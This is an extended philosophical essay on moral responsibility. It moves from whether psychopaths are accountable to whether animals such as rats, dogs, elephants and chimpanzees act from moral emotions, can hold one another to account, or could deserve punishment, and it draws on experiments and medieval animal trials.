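In "The Trouble with Psychopaths" (2011), Watson agrees with Talbert that a psychopath's malice is real and attributable to him. Unlike a bear that mauls a hiker because it is hungry, a psychopath who torments someone for pleasure aims at that person's suffering and enjoys it, which reflects very badly on him. But Watson agrees with Shoemaker that the psychopath is not accountable, because he cannot recognise that other people have the standing to demand anything of him.

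This explains much of the bitten woman's uncertainty. She makes no mistake in calling the psychopath cruel, despising him and warning her friends about him, whereas she would be mistaken to think a frightened dog was spiteful. But she would be foolish to wait for an apology, and one from him would not be worth having. Sinnott-Armstrong divides responsibility in the same way and concludes that courts should not punish psychopaths.

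Watson accepts that the psychopath bore his victim ill will, and resentment is ordinarily a response to ill will. To show that her resentment is out of place, Watson has to rely on his older claim that resentment is a demand, which faces the same difficulty here as it did with the camp guard who cannot feel guilt. Watson is more convincing about the rest of accountability. If the victim wants the psychopath to feel guilty and make amends, she wants something he cannot give.

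His position is also easier to defend for malice than for neglect. Suppose the psychopath promises to collect her from hospital and forgets, because her convenience never crosses his mind. He did not want her to suffer, so he was not malicious. If he could not have cared about her, his forgetting may show only that he is unreliable, which is a good reason not to rely on him again but a poor reason to resent him.

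### If the deficit is not real

All these arguments assume that psychopaths cannot see other people's suffering as a reason. If Larsen is right, the arguments may still be sound, but they do not apply to the people clinicians call psychopaths. Someone with the diagnosis who robs and beats a stranger could have seen why he should not, and would be accountable in the same way as any other robber. Kennett's argument would also be weaker, because without amoral psychopaths there is no contrast with autistic people to explain.

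The law uses the diagnosis in contradictory ways. Larsen told Big Brains, a University of Chicago podcast, that when Ted Bundy's lawyers considered an insanity defence in the 1970s, Cleckley testified that Bundy was a psychopath and therefore not insane. In 2009, lawyers for another murderer, Brian Dugan, used the diagnosis to argue that he was *less* responsible, and called a neuroscientist to testify that psychopaths' brains are abnormal. More often, Larsen says, the diagnosis counts against people. It makes judges less likely to reduce a sentence and parole boards less likely to release a prisoner, because they believe that psychopaths are dangerous and cannot change.

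Denying that psychopaths have a deficit in moral understanding would not always mean treating them more harshly. It would remove an excuse, but also a common reason for giving up on them. Sinnott-Armstrong wants courts to find psychopaths not guilty by reason of insanity, or something similar, and to confine them securely for treatment. If psychopaths can appreciate that their crimes are wrong, courts would then be treating responsible adults as patients, and perhaps confining them for longer than a prison sentence would have lasted.

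The evidence fits a partial deficit better than a complete one or none. Some people with the diagnosis probably notice others' fear less readily and are less troubled by it, but once someone points it out, they can still understand that it matters. A man like this might frighten his girlfriend by driving too fast and not realise how bad it is for her. If she tells him and he slows down, he has treated her fear as a reason to slow down. If he understands her and speeds up, she can hold him to account.

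## Animals that act from moral emotions

Some animals will go hungry or work hard to end another animal's distress, though presumably they could never explain why distress matters. They seem to be the reverse of psychopaths, who, as philosophers describe them, know what other people condemn but are unmoved by a victim's pain. If the other animal's distress is what moves these animals, they respond to a moral reason, which raises the question of whether they are responsible for what they do.

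### Hunger and electric shocks

In the 1964 experiments, most of the rhesus monkeys went hungry rather than work a device that fed them but shocked another monkey. Simoneau-Gilbert notes that these results were taken as evidence of altruism in a nonhuman species.

The monkey that went without food for twelve days must have had a strong motive, but it may have cared about its neighbour or only wanted the screaming to stop. The experimenters could have tested this by adding a lever that closed a soundproof shutter between the cages while the shocks continued. A monkey that only wanted to escape the noise would close the shutter and eat.

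The monkeys also helped only by doing nothing, which a frightened animal might do anyway. Later researchers looked for animals that would act to help.

### Rats that open doors

In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) put a rat in an arena with a cagemate locked in a narrow tube. The free rat could release the other by tipping over the door, which nobody had trained it to do. Each rat had one session a day for 12 days. Of the 30 free rats, 23 learned to open the door regularly, on average after about a week. Another 40 rats faced a tube that was empty or held a toy rat, and only 5 learned to open it. Some of these 40 had a free cagemate behind a screen, so the presence of another rat alone did not explain the difference.

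At first the rats froze when the door fell, as if it had startled them. By the second week they opened it soon after the session began, nearly always with their heads, and no longer froze, so they were probably not knocking it over by accident. In another version of the experiment, a second tube held five chocolate chips. The free rats opened both tubes about equally quickly and ate 3.5 of the chips on average, leaving the rest for the cagemate. Rats with no cagemate to free ate 4.8.

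Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues tested whether the rats just wanted company. They took nine rats that had already learned to free a cagemate and changed the tube so that it opened into a separate area. The rats kept opening it for a cagemate but eventually stopped when it was empty. However, *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* (Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues, 2024) cites later experiments in which rats without this earlier experience did not keep releasing a trapped rat into a more distant chamber. The nine rats may therefore have been continuing a habit they had formed when company was the reward, although habit alone does not explain why they stopped opening the empty tube.

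Nugroho and colleagues also doubt that the trapped rats were distressed. Rats live in burrows, which a tube resembles. In an earlier experiment, rats that had been locked in a tube for ten minutes learned to press a lever to get back in. When Nugroho and colleagues tried to replicate this experiment, they locked rats in a tube during four sessions and then let them go where they liked. The rats still spent more time in and near the tube than expected by chance. If a trapped rat is fairly comfortable, its cagemate has no suffering to respond to. A study of mice, *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint Tool*, likewise attributes apparent rescues to an interest in the tube.

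*Rats demonstrate helping behavior toward a soaked conspecific* (Sato, Tan and colleagues, 2015) avoids this problem by using a pool of water instead of a tube. The researchers put one rat in the pool and another in a dry area, with a door between them. The dry rats quickly learned to let a soaked cagemate out. Discover's *Rats Forgo Treats to Rescue a Distressed Cage Mate* (2015) reports that only one rat in eight opened the door when there was no water. If the rats had wanted company, they should have opened the door for a dry cagemate too. When the rats could either free a soaked cagemate or open a door to a treat, they usually freed the cagemate first. Not every attempt to repeat the basic result has succeeded.

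The rats' own feelings seem to be part of the explanation. According to *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, rats on an anti-anxiety drug still opened a tube to get chocolate but did not open one to free a cagemate. This is hard to explain if they wanted company, but two other explanations fit equally well. The drug may have stopped the rats from being upset about their cagemate, or it may have removed an unpleasant feeling of their own that they would otherwise have opened the tube to relieve. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues also leave this open, concluding that the rats act to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat".

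These two motives can overlap. A woman who helps a crying child is usually upset by the crying and relieved when it stops. That doesn't make her selfish, though she would be if she were just as happy to leave the room. The rats in the 2011 experiment could have kept to the walls, as rats tend to do in an open space, but they spent more time near the tube than rats with an empty tube did. That is some evidence of interest in the cagemate, though not necessarily of concern for it.

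In *Animal empathy reconsidered*, Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026) review the dispute and doubt that further experiments will show that rats have either full human empathy or none. They think rats have a variant of it, and suggest describing each species by how well it registers another's feelings, situation and thoughts, and by how flexible and socially coordinated its response is. This seems to summarize the evidence better than a yes or no, but a species could do well on most of these measures without being moved by another's suffering for the other's sake.

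### Rowlands's morally laden emotions

Even if a rat is upset about its cagemate, Korsgaard would deny that the rat acts morally, because it cannot ask whether it should act on the feeling. Rowlands argues that such reflection gives people no special control over their motives, so an animal's motive can be moral without it. But he must also explain how a feeling can be moral in an animal that has no moral thoughts.

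Rowlands (2012) opens *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, a lecture that summarises his book, with an elephant called Grace. Eleanor, the matriarch of another elephant family, is dying and has collapsed. Grace lifts her to her feet and gently pushes her to make her walk. When Eleanor falls again, Grace cries out, tries to lift her, and stays beside her for an hour as it gets dark. Rowlands leaves it to scientists to discover what moved Grace, and argues only that nothing in the idea of a moral motive rules out compassion.

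On his theory, an emotion can go wrong in two ways. Suppose Smith is indignant because he thinks Jones snubbed him. If she did no such thing, his indignation is mistaken. If she did snub him, but he had been insufferable and deserved it, his indignation is misguided. For it not to be misguided, it must be true that Jones was *wrong* to snub him. Rowlands uses this second kind of failure to define a morally laden emotion. An emotion is morally laden if:

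1. there is a proposition that makes a moral claim, and
2. this proposition must be true if the emotion is not misguided.

The definition does not require whoever has the emotion to believe the proposition, or even to be able to think it.

Taken literally, Rowlands's definition counts too many emotions as moral. "Torture is wrong" is true whatever anybody feels, so it is true whenever a cat's fear of a vacuum cleaner is not misguided, and the cat's fear would then be a moral emotion. Rowlands can avoid this because he also says that the truth of the proposition makes sense of the emotion. The wrongness of the snub makes sense of Smith's indignation, but the cat's fear has nothing to do with the wrongness of torture.

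An animal that acts from a moral emotion is a moral subject, but Rowlands denies that this makes it a moral agent. To illustrate the difference, he imagines that his wife has hypnotised him to feel an irresistible urge to mop the floor whenever she says "Rosebud". He would have a motive for mopping but would deserve no credit for it.

Mopping is not a moral act, so the example needs a small change to support his view of animals. Suppose the hypnosis made the man unable to ignore anyone in pain. He would deserve no credit for becoming like this, but he would help people because they were suffering, and it seems natural to call that motive kind.

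### The dog on the highway

One of Rowlands's examples is a dog in Chile that was hit by a vehicle and lay unconscious on a busy highway. Another dog made its way through the traffic and dragged the injured one to safety. His theory applies to the rescuer as follows:

1. The dog is upset that its companion is lying hurt in the road. If the companion were only asleep in a quiet lane, the emotion would be mistaken.
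2. The emotion makes sense only if it is bad that the companion is hurt. If this were not bad, the emotion would be misguided.
3. That it is bad for the companion to be hurt is a moral claim, and it is true. The emotion is therefore morally laden, even though the dog cannot think "This is bad".
4. The emotion makes the dog drag its companion away, so the dog acts from a moral consideration.

Rowlands also requires, in a passage Delon quotes, that a minimal moral subject's sensitivity to good and bad come from a reliable mechanism. A single rescue could be a fluke. If the dog drags anything soft out of a road, including rubbish bags, it is not responding to suffering.

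The first step is the hardest to establish. The dog may have wanted its companion back much as it would want a lost toy. Its emotion would then make sense if losing the companion were bad *for the rescuer*, which is not a moral claim. We can't tell from a single rescue which emotion the dog had. It would help to know whether the dog would have rescued a stranger, or whether it calmed down once its companion was safe but out of sight.

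The same difficulty arises with Binti Jua, a gorilla at Brookfield Zoo in Illinois. Hooley recounts that in 1996 a three-year-old boy fell about twenty feet into her enclosure and lost consciousness. She cradled him, growled at other gorillas that came near, and carried him to the zoo staff. But the staff had trained her in mothering with stuffed toys, so she may have taken the boy for another toy. Rowlands replies that such explanations are sometimes compatible with a moral emotion. For example, her training might explain how she knew what to do with the boy, but not why she growled at the others.

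If Binti Jua did act from concern, Rowlands thinks she deserves a kind of moral respect instead of praise. According to Hooley, Rowlands reserves praise for those who are responsible for what they do, and distinguishes respect, which is for beings that can act, from admiration, which people can also feel for a painting. Rowlands can therefore value what the gorilla did without treating her as a moral agent.

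### Feeling that suffering is bad

Rowlands's definition allows an animal's emotion to have moral content even if the animal cannot think that content. One might object that the moral content is then only in the observer's description, as when a thermometer tracks whether a child has a fever without representing fevers as bad.

Simoneau-Gilbert offers an answer that starts from emotional contagion, or catching another's emotion, which many psychologists consider the most basic form of empathy. Her argument has three steps:

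1. An empathetic animal's feeling is directed at another individual that is suffering.
2. The animal suffers in tune with that individual.
3. Because it feels something similar, it has access to the badness of the other's suffering.

The third step is plausible if the first is true. People learn that burns are bad mainly by being burned, and information about nerves can't replace that experience. Similarly, someone who feels a little of another's fear has some idea of what is wrong with being afraid. The rapist who had been scared himself and said it "wasn't unpleasant" seems to have lacked this understanding. A monkey that shares its neighbour's terror may grasp why terror is bad better than he did, even though he knew the word for what his victims felt.

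The first step is more doubtful, since an animal might catch a feeling from another without realising where it came from. A baby that starts to cry because the other babies on the ward are crying may only feel miserable. If so, it has access only to the badness of its own state. Simoneau-Gilbert needs evidence that the animal's distress is about the other individual, such as attempts to comfort that individual or get it out of danger.

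Feeling another's distress is not enough to make an animal help. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues point out that a rat overwhelmed by shared distress may be unable to move, so a rat that helps must keep its own distress under control. Nugroho and colleagues quote researchers who first tested rats with a cylinder so small that the trapped rat struggled and soiled itself. The free rats stayed away. Nugroho and colleagues count this as evidence against empathy in rats, but an animal can feel empathy and still flee. Some people who run from a burning car are horrified by what is happening to the people inside.

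Simoneau-Gilbert then argues that an animal has access to what makes causing suffering wrong if it has access to the badness of suffering and can recognise when someone causes it intentionally. She calls these epistemic capacities, meaning capacities to grasp moral facts, and thinks they make an animal a moral agent to some degree. She goes further than Rowlands, who thinks animals have too little moral understanding to really be agents. But a dog watching a vet operate might see that the wound is bad and that the vet inflicted it intentionally, even though the vet does nothing wrong. Seeing both is therefore not enough to see that someone should not have acted as he did.

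### Responding to a reason and acting for one

Ring, in *The Moral Agency of Animals*, criticises Rowlands on different grounds. She argues that his moral subjects respond to moral reasons but do not act *for* them. She thinks an agent acts for a moral reason only if the agent itself can track the reason and the action is normative, meaning roughly that it is subject to standards the agent can follow or violate.

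Suppose two dogs stop biting when a playmate yelps. The first stops because yelps make it flinch. The second stops because the playmate is hurt, and would also stop if it saw the playmate limp away silently. The playmate's pain is a reason for both to stop, but only the second seems to stop for that reason. Neither dog has to reflect on its motives or think of the pain *as* a reason. If this is all that tracking requires, Rowlands could accept Ring's distinction and say that his moral subjects are like the second dog. He already requires a reliable mechanism, which rules out some accidental responses.

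If acting for a reason also requires the dog to be aware of a standard, fewer animals will qualify. Ring still thinks some do, because they live by social norms about harming others and sharing food. In her view, Rowlands denies that they are responsible only because he confuses moral agency with moral autonomy, an ideal of self-government that some humans aim at. So her objection implies that fewer animals qualify than Rowlands thinks, but that some may be more responsible than he allows.

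### Delon's dilemma

Rowlands wants animals to have real moral motives without being responsible. Delon thinks this combination is unstable, at least for anyone who bases responsibility on quality of will. On Arpaly's view, Huckleberry Finn deserves praise because he is moved by what makes it right to help Jim, even though he thinks helping is wrong. Rowlands describes the dog on the highway in nearly the same way, since it is moved by what makes the rescue good and has no opinion about whether the rescue is right. This leaves two options:

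- A morally laden emotion is genuine moral concern. The dog then shows good will, and it is responsible for the rescue.
- A morally laden emotion falls short of moral concern. The dog is then not responsible, but calling it a moral subject means less than it seemed to.

Arpaly would choose the second option, because she thinks dogs cannot track what matters morally. Delon reports that Jennifer Burgis and Asia Ferrin choose the first. Burgis argues that some animals understand morally relevant considerations well enough to meet Arpaly's standard. Ferrin argues that empathy is enough for acting on moral reasons, and that apes, elephants, whales and dolphins have it to varying degrees.

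The first option implies that animals might also be responsible for bad behavior, which defenders of animal morality rarely discuss. If Grace is responsible for trying to help Eleanor, an elephant that walked past might be responsible for its indifference, and orcas that torment baby seals might be responsible for cruelty. Delon worries about how people would act on such judgments. He cites research by Jared Piazza, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin, who found that people give less moral standing to animals they see as harmful, regardless of how intelligent or sentient the animals are. Farmers who already dislike wolves might treat them worse if they thought wolves were wicked. This is a good reason to be careful about calling animals cruel, but it doesn't affect whether any animals are cruel.

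Rowlands can escape the dilemma by denying that good will is enough for responsibility, and Delon accepts that his own argument assumes it is enough. But Delon adds that Rowlands has not explained why responsibility should require more. Rowlands has argued that a motive can be moral without any scrutiny or control, so he needs some other reason to set a higher standard for responsibility.

Rowlands could find one in the arguments about blame. If blaming someone means making a demand of her, she has to be able to understand the demand, whether or not scrutinising her motives gives her control over them. The dog on the highway could not understand such a demand, however deep its concern for its companion. But this reply supports Rowlands only on accountability, and gives him no reason to deny that the rescue reflects well on the dog.

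### The Bulger and Hitler cases

Rowlands uses two human examples to argue that someone can act from moral motives without being responsible for the act. The first is the murder of James Bulger by two ten-year-olds, Robert Thompson and Jon Venables. Under questioning, they revealed that they had planned to abduct and kill a child that day. Rowlands thinks that they were too young to be responsible but that it would be absurd to deny their motives were evil.

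Delon replies that if the boys' motives were evil, quality-of-will views imply that they were responsible to some extent. A court convicted them, presumably partly because of those motives. He also thinks that their motives might have been pathological instead of immoral, and that Rowlands needs an argument to show otherwise. He suggests that we may judge children's motives partly to educate them or to protect society, and that these purposes do not apply to animals.

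The last point is the weakest, because whether it is useful to judge a motive doesn't affect whether the motive is evil. The first point is more serious. Children far younger than ten can usually see that hurting someone is wrong even when an adult allows it, so the boys are a poor example of agents who lack moral understanding. A better example for Rowlands would be the four-year-old who bites out of spite. The child means to hurt, and his spite is ugly, but he understands much less than the boys do about what others can demand of him.

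In the second case, Rowlands imagines that determinism is true and so nobody is responsible for anything. He says we might then decline to blame Hitler, but it would be very strange to say that Hitler's motives fell outside the scope of morality. Delon agrees that the motives would still be abhorrent. But he thinks that anyone who judges motives without asking whether the agent controlled them is close to a quality-of-will view, on which Hitler would be responsible after all. He adds that such a view is simpler because it gives the same answer about Hitler's motives and his responsibility.

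Rowlands seems to have the better argument here. Someone who believes, even mistakenly, that determinism rules out responsibility can say without contradiction that Hitler was full of hatred and that hatred is evil. The idea of an evil motive therefore does not include the idea of responsibility. However, Hitler could reflect on his motives and argue for them at length, so his case shows at most that a moral motive can exist without responsibility, not that it can exist without the ability to reflect. Rowlands needs the second claim for animals, and he has to rely on his account of emotions to support it.

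### Appraisal without accountability

One way Delon considers of making animal responsibility less alarming is to say that it comes in degrees, so an elephant that acts from a little concern is a little praiseworthy. He doubts that people would respect such distinctions in practice, since they already blame children and people with mental disabilities more than they should. This is a fair warning about how people behave, but it does not show that animals cannot be slightly responsible.

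Delon prefers to separate attributability from accountability. Watson restricts appraisals of character to agents that can adopt ends, but Delon thinks such appraisals can also apply to animals with moral emotions. People could then judge a dog brave or an elephant caring without holding either accountable. Delon says he was at first inclined to see such distinctions as ad hoc, but is now inclined to accept them because philosophers already need different senses of responsibility for humans.

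This solution gives Rowlands most of what he wanted. His moral subjects become agents whose acts can reflect well or badly on them but who owe nobody an explanation. Delon would call this responsibility and Rowlands would not, but their disagreement seems to be mostly about the word. We also need not conclude that animals deserve praise but never blame. If the dog on the highway acted out of concern, the rescue reflects well on it. If an orca torments a seal because it enjoys the seal's panic, that reflects badly on the orca, even though nobody can reasonably demand that it stop.

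Whether the orca is cruel depends largely on what it enjoys. A cat that plays with a mouse may like the way the mouse moves and be just as happy with a piece of string. If the orca would lose interest in a seal that thrashed about in the same way but felt nothing, it would be hard not to call it cruel. If it would keep playing, the seal's suffering is not what attracts it. The orca might still be indifferent to that suffering, but indifference reflects badly on an animal only if it could have cared.

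## Whether animals can be accountable to one another or to us

People cannot reasonably demand that an orca stop tormenting a seal, because the orca would not understand the demand. Another orca might be better placed to object. Social animals seem to expect certain treatment from members of their group and often react when they don't get it. If one animal can complain about another's behavior, and the other can understand the complaint, the two might hold each other accountable without human help.

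### Responsibility as taking part in a practice

Bailey, in *Who Calls the Shots?*, points out that "moral community" has two meanings. It can mean all the beings that are owed moral concern, or a group whose members have expectations of one another and responsibilities to one another. Writers such as Regan put animals only in the first community. Behdadi, in *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency*, argues that some of them belong to the second:

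1. An entity is a moral agent if it takes part in a practice of holding others responsible.
2. Dogs, wolves and their relatives take part in such practices.
3. So they are moral agents.

Behdadi contrasts this with the usual approach, which lists the mental capacities a moral agent must have and then checks whether animals have them. The first premise comes from Strawson and his followers, including McKenna, who compares holding someone responsible to a conversation.

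Such a conversation doesn't require words. Behdadi imagines a man shoving her in a cafeteria queue. She asks for an explanation by saying "ouch" and giving him a disapproving look, and he gives one by looking surprised and lifting his open hands.

The practice-focused approach still requires individual capacities, however. Behdadi says that a participant must be able to recognise norms, adopt them as its own, and understand and respond to other participants' reactions. These requirements are close to those Watson and McGeer set for being open to blame. Ring, who also bases animals' responsibility on their social practices, explicitly says that it depends on individual capacities too. The practice-focused approach is therefore more useful as a guide to where to look for evidence than as a replacement for capacity requirements. A dog that drags its companion off a road may show concern, but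 what happens between two dogs after one has hurt the other is better evidence of accountability.

### Play among dogs

Dogs hurt each other fairly often in play, so play is a good place to look for accountability between animals. A dog that wants to play makes a "play bow", crouching on its forelegs with its rear in the air. If the other dog is facing away, the first dog barks, bumps into it or paws at it before bowing, and then often pauses as if waiting for an answer. The bow at this stage is an invitation, not a demand or an apology. The dog may not know what the other can see, since it could simply have learned that bowing to another dog's back doesn't start a game.

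During play, stronger dogs bite less hard than they could, and sometimes roll onto their backs to let a weaker partner get on top. Behdadi thinks they have adopted a norm against hurting. The simpler explanation is that they want to avoid the consequences of being rough. Behdadi replies that a large dog has little to fear from a small one, yet play seldom turns into a fight even between dogs of very different sizes. This is a good answer if the feared consequence is a bite, but the large dog may also fear that the small one will walk away and leave it with nobody to play with. A useful test would be whether a dog still bites gently when its partner cannot leave.

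Behdadi's best example is how dogs respond when one bites too hard during play. In one observation, a dog named Jethro bit another, Zeke, hard enough to stop their game, and then bowed to him. Other dogs in Zeke's position have cocked their heads and squinted, as if wondering what went wrong. Behdadi interprets Zeke's reaction as a demand for an explanation, and Jethro's bow as an acknowledgment that he broke a rule. But Zeke might have stopped because the bite hurt and he was no longer sure it was a game, and Jethro might have bowed because he wanted to keep playing. Dogs also use this bow to start a game, before any rule has been broken.

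Even if the simpler explanation is right, the bow may partly serve as an excuse. If Zeke takes it to mean that Jethro was only playing, he learns that Jethro bore him no ill will, which is what Strawson thinks an excuse shows. Someone who apologizes also accepts that the victim had reason to complain. A dog that tried to make up for a hard bite when it did not want to keep playing would be better evidence of an apology. Dogs do approach each other peacefully after fights, which is closer to an apology, but they may only be trying to ease tension.

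Dogs also avoid or chase off those that keep biting too hard, or that invite others to play and then attack them. This looks like punishment for cheating, but dogs could do it without holding the offender responsible, just as a puppy can avoid porcupines without blaming them. Behdadi adds that adult dogs tolerate roughness from youngsters, much as people make allowances for children, but this might be because a puppy is no threat. A better test would compare two adults that bite equally hard, one out of clumsiness and the other in an attack. If the victim forgave the clumsy one sooner, it would be responding to something like quality of will.

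Behdadi gives a further argument for the richer interpretations. Humans and canids both live in groups, where conflict is harmful, and their practices serve the same function of keeping the peace. Behdadi argues that these practices also work through the same mechanisms, such as a disposition to adopt norms. The shared function is plausible but does not establish shared mechanisms. Bats and beetles, for example, both use wings to fly, but their wings are built quite differently. The dispute is about whether dogs adopt norms or only learn what ends a game.

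### What chimpanzees expect of one another

An experiment on chimpanzees comes closer to separating anger at a loss from anger at the one who caused it. In 2007 Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello gave chimpanzees a rope they could pull to collapse a table and put another chimpanzee's food out of reach. The chimpanzees were more likely to pull the rope if the other chimpanzee had stolen the food from them than if an experimenter had taken it and given it to the other chimpanzee. They lost their food in both cases, so frustration alone cannot explain the difference, and they seem to have reacted to what the other chimpanzee did.

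Retaliating against a thief is different from enforcing a rule against theft. In 2012 Katrin Riedl and colleagues found that dominant chimpanzees punished chimpanzees that stole food from them but not those that stole from others, even when the victim was a relative. Observations outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. Simoneau-Gilbert describes a case reported by the primatologist Jane Goodall in which a young chimpanzee called Freud played so roughly with the younger Prof that Prof screamed. Prof's sister threatened Freud, and the quarrel drew in both families. Simoneau-Gilbert thinks this makes it plausible that chimpanzees feel a form of indignation. But the chimpanzees sided with their own relatives, so they may have acted out of loyalty rather than indignation.

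Chimpanzees also have expectations that have little to do with harm. Subordinates greet the dominant male by bowing and grunting, and a rival who stops greeting him is challenging his position. Greeting him could be a norm without being a moral one. Delon similarly says that dogs in a park may play by tacit rules that are not moral. The ethologist Marc Bekoff and the philosopher Jessica Pierce think that many species follow moral norms, but that each has its own morality, so that a wolf is a moral agent only among wolves.

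The disagreement is partly about words. Willows and Baynes-Rock observe that Bekoff and Kant mean different things by morality, since Kant thought moral concepts originate entirely in reason. But the disagreement is also about what the animals are sensitive to. The moral/conventional task helps to settle this for children, but researchers can't ask a chimpanzee its questions. They could still observe whether a chimpanzee is gentler with a playmate that is in pain when no dominant animal is around to object. If it is, the pain itself seems to matter to it, and the norm it is following is at least about something moral.

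### Anger as an expectation

Simoneau-Gilbert argues that an animal's anger can itself be a basic form of blame. She builds on her claim about empathy:

1. An empathetic animal has access to what makes it wrong to cause suffering intentionally.
2. It forms relationships with members of its group, and these lead it to expect that they will not intentionally hurt it.
3. When one of them does, its anger expresses this expectation and warns the offender to stop.
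4. An offender that recognises the anger can change its behaviour, so the animals can hold each other responsible.

The argument depends on what "expect" means. A man who expects his printer to work is only predicting that it will, even if he gets angry when it jams. If he expects a friend to keep a promise, he thinks she *ought* to keep it. Shoemaker has suggested that angry babies and bears may only be frustrated at not getting what they want. If so, they are more like the man with the printer.

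Simoneau-Gilbert replies that animals do not treat one another as malfunctioning objects. At a sanctuary in Florida, other chimpanzees tolerated odd behaviour from Knuckles, who has cerebral palsy. Chimpanzees can also make up after a fight, which nobody does with an object. At another sanctuary, Gordo and Willy B tried to bite each other's fingers off. The next morning Gordo, who was unhurt, went up to Willy B, panted in a friendly way and offered him his own fingers and toes.

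She recognises that both cases have other explanations. The chimpanzees may have tolerated Knuckles because they noticed he was weak or had learned what to expect from him. Gordo may only have been letting Willy B know that he would not bite again. His approach suggests he cared about the relationship, but people also make up after quarrels in which neither thinks the other did anything wrong. The rope experiment supports Simoneau-Gilbert better, because it suggests that a chimpanzee's anger depends on what another did to it. But a chimpanzee could resist a thief without thinking that the thief had no right to the food.

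That gap matters if Watson is right that blame is a moral demand, and that such a demand makes sense only if its target can understand it. A chimpanzee that sees bared teeth and backs off has understood a threat. If it backs off because it sees that it has hurt the other, it has also responded to the reason behind the complaint, but it may still not realize that the other was entitled to complain. Darwall's account requires a grasp of the other's authority, so a chimpanzee without one would not be accountable even to its own group. Shoemaker's account gives empathy a larger role, so the same chimpanzee might be accountable for deliberately hurting another chimpanzee in front of it, though not for much else.

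### Making a complaint without being open to one

Watson's requirement applies to the animal that receives a demand, and the animal that makes the demand may only have to meet a weaker requirement. In a later paper, *Blame as participant anger*, Behdadi (2024) distinguishes the "claimant", who blames, from the "defendant", who is blamed. Philosophers have mostly asked who can be a defendant. Behdadi thinks toddlers and dogs may be able to blame others even if they could not fairly be blamed for most or all of what they do.

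In one of Behdadi's examples, a dog named Molly is resting on a couch when a visitor reaches for her head. She ducks away and licks her snout. When he keeps trying, she pins back her ears, growls, and finally snaps at the air. If this is blame, the visitor is an appropriate target, because he can understand that he has been rude.

Behdadi acknowledges that Molly may just want the hand to go away. If she reacted differently to a visitor who brushed against her head by accident, that would be some evidence of blame, and Behdadi cites research suggesting that dogs take people's intentions into account. But Molly could distinguish the two cases because a hand that reaches for her on purpose is likely to come back. She would not need to think that the visitor owed her any respect. He does owe her some, whatever she thinks, and her growl gives him a good reason to stop. A dog can therefore make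 people aware of a legitimate complaint without being able to think of it as one.

### Whether dogs answer to people

In *Nonhuman Animals Are Morally Responsible*, Ferrin (2019) bases responsibility on quality of will and concludes that some animals are responsible for what they do. Ferrin adds that people may find it difficult to hold animals responsible because people and animals cannot communicate well or understand each other. On a quality-of-will view, this difficulty is only practical, and the animal can still be responsible. But if accountability requires understanding a demand, a wolf might be accountable to its pack, whose anger it can read, and not to people.

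Simoneau-Gilbert accepts this about most wild animals. She thinks dogs are different because they live with people and can read them. Dogs understand about 30 words on average, respond to faces and tones of voice, and try to make peace with their owners after a scolding. In one study, 13 of 15 dogs seemed to enjoy praise at least as much as food. Simoneau-Gilbert concludes that blaming a dog for biting someone in its family could be justified, since the dog can grasp both that the bite hurt and what the family's anger means. She is less sure about cats, which recognise their own names but often don't come when called.

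This evidence shows that dogs care whether people are pleased with them, but not that they can tell whether displeasure is deserved. Alexandra Horowitz tested something close to this in 2009. Owners told their dogs not to eat a treat and left the room, and the dog sometimes ate it while they were away. Horowitz then told the owners, not always truthfully, what their dogs had done. The dogs looked "guilty" when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the treat. A guilty look is therefore poor evidence that a dog accepts a complaint.

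But eating a forbidden treat hurts nobody, so the dogs had only an order to guide them. A dog that bites a child hears the child scream. If it lets go because of the scream, and the owner shouts at that moment, the dog may connect the shouting with the hurt. Carol does roughly the same when she sees that she has upset her colleague, though she also understands that the colleague is complaining. Simoneau-Gilbert herself limits dogs' responsibility. She thinks it makes no sense to blame them for negligence, and she contrasts training a dog with educating a child, who learns *why* an act is wrong.

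A dog might be accountable to its owner for a deliberate bite, but only in a limited sense that leaves out most of what people demand of one another. Even then, the dog must be moved by the hurt it caused. If it stops biting only because the owner shouts, the owner has trained it without holding it accountable.

### Punishing animals

If animals can be accountable, some of them might deserve punishment. Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve punishment for what they did, whether or not punishing them does any good. In *Punishing Moral Animals*, Shupe (2021) argues that if retributivism is true and some animals are moral agents, then some of them deserve punishment in some circumstances. Shupe also explores the idea that people are best placed to punish them.

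Most of the philosophers in this debate can avoid the conclusion that animals can deserve to suffer for what they do. Korsgaard and Rowlands deny that animals are moral agents. Delon can say that an orca's cruelty reflects badly on it but that nobody may hold it to account, so agency does not entail desert. Behdadi could reject retributivism, since a practice of blame might be justified by how it shapes those who take part in it. The conclusion is harder for Simoneau-Gilbert to avoid, because she says that people can blame a trained adult dog for what it did, and not just to improve its behaviour. She could still hold that a dog that deserves a reproach does not deserve to suffer.

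Shupe's suggestion that people should do the punishing is also hard to reconcile with the idea that accountability depends on shared practices. If a wolf has wronged another wolf, the complaint belongs to the pack, and the wolf is far more likely to understand the pack's anger than being caged by people.

Many people seem to think that animals can deserve to suffer. In *Judging the Goring Ox*, Goodwin and Benforado (2014) studied the punishment of animals because it separates retribution from deterrence. Punishing a human offender may discourage other people, but killing a shark will not discourage other sharks. They found that people thought an animal that had attacked someone deserved to be killed more than a nearly identical animal of the same species did. This helps to explain why people want to punish animals, but the feeling that an animal deserves punishment can be mistaken, just as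 anger at a printer can be.

Medieval courts appeared to act on such feelings. In 1444 a pig named Verray killed a girl in the fields of Saint-Prix in France, and the legal records describe the killing as murder. Courts that tried animals often followed their ordinary procedures, including imprisonment and public execution at the town gallows. They could be careful about guilt. At Savigny in 1457, a court condemned a sow for killing a five-year-old boy but spared her six piglets because nobody could prove that they had taken part.

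Rowlands mentions these trials when he explains why it makes no sense to hold animals responsible. The trials seem to ignore the requirement that the target of a demand understand it, since no pig could understand or answer the charge. Behdadi's account does not support the trials either, because Verray was subjected to a human practice that he could not take part in.

Perhaps the courts were addressing the townspeople and wanted to affirm publicly that the girl's death mattered. Blame can serve that purpose even when its target is dead or will not listen. But a pig that attacks a child has not claimed that her life is worthless, so the court has no such claim to reject. The court could have mourned the girl and had the pig killed to protect other children without calling it a murderer.
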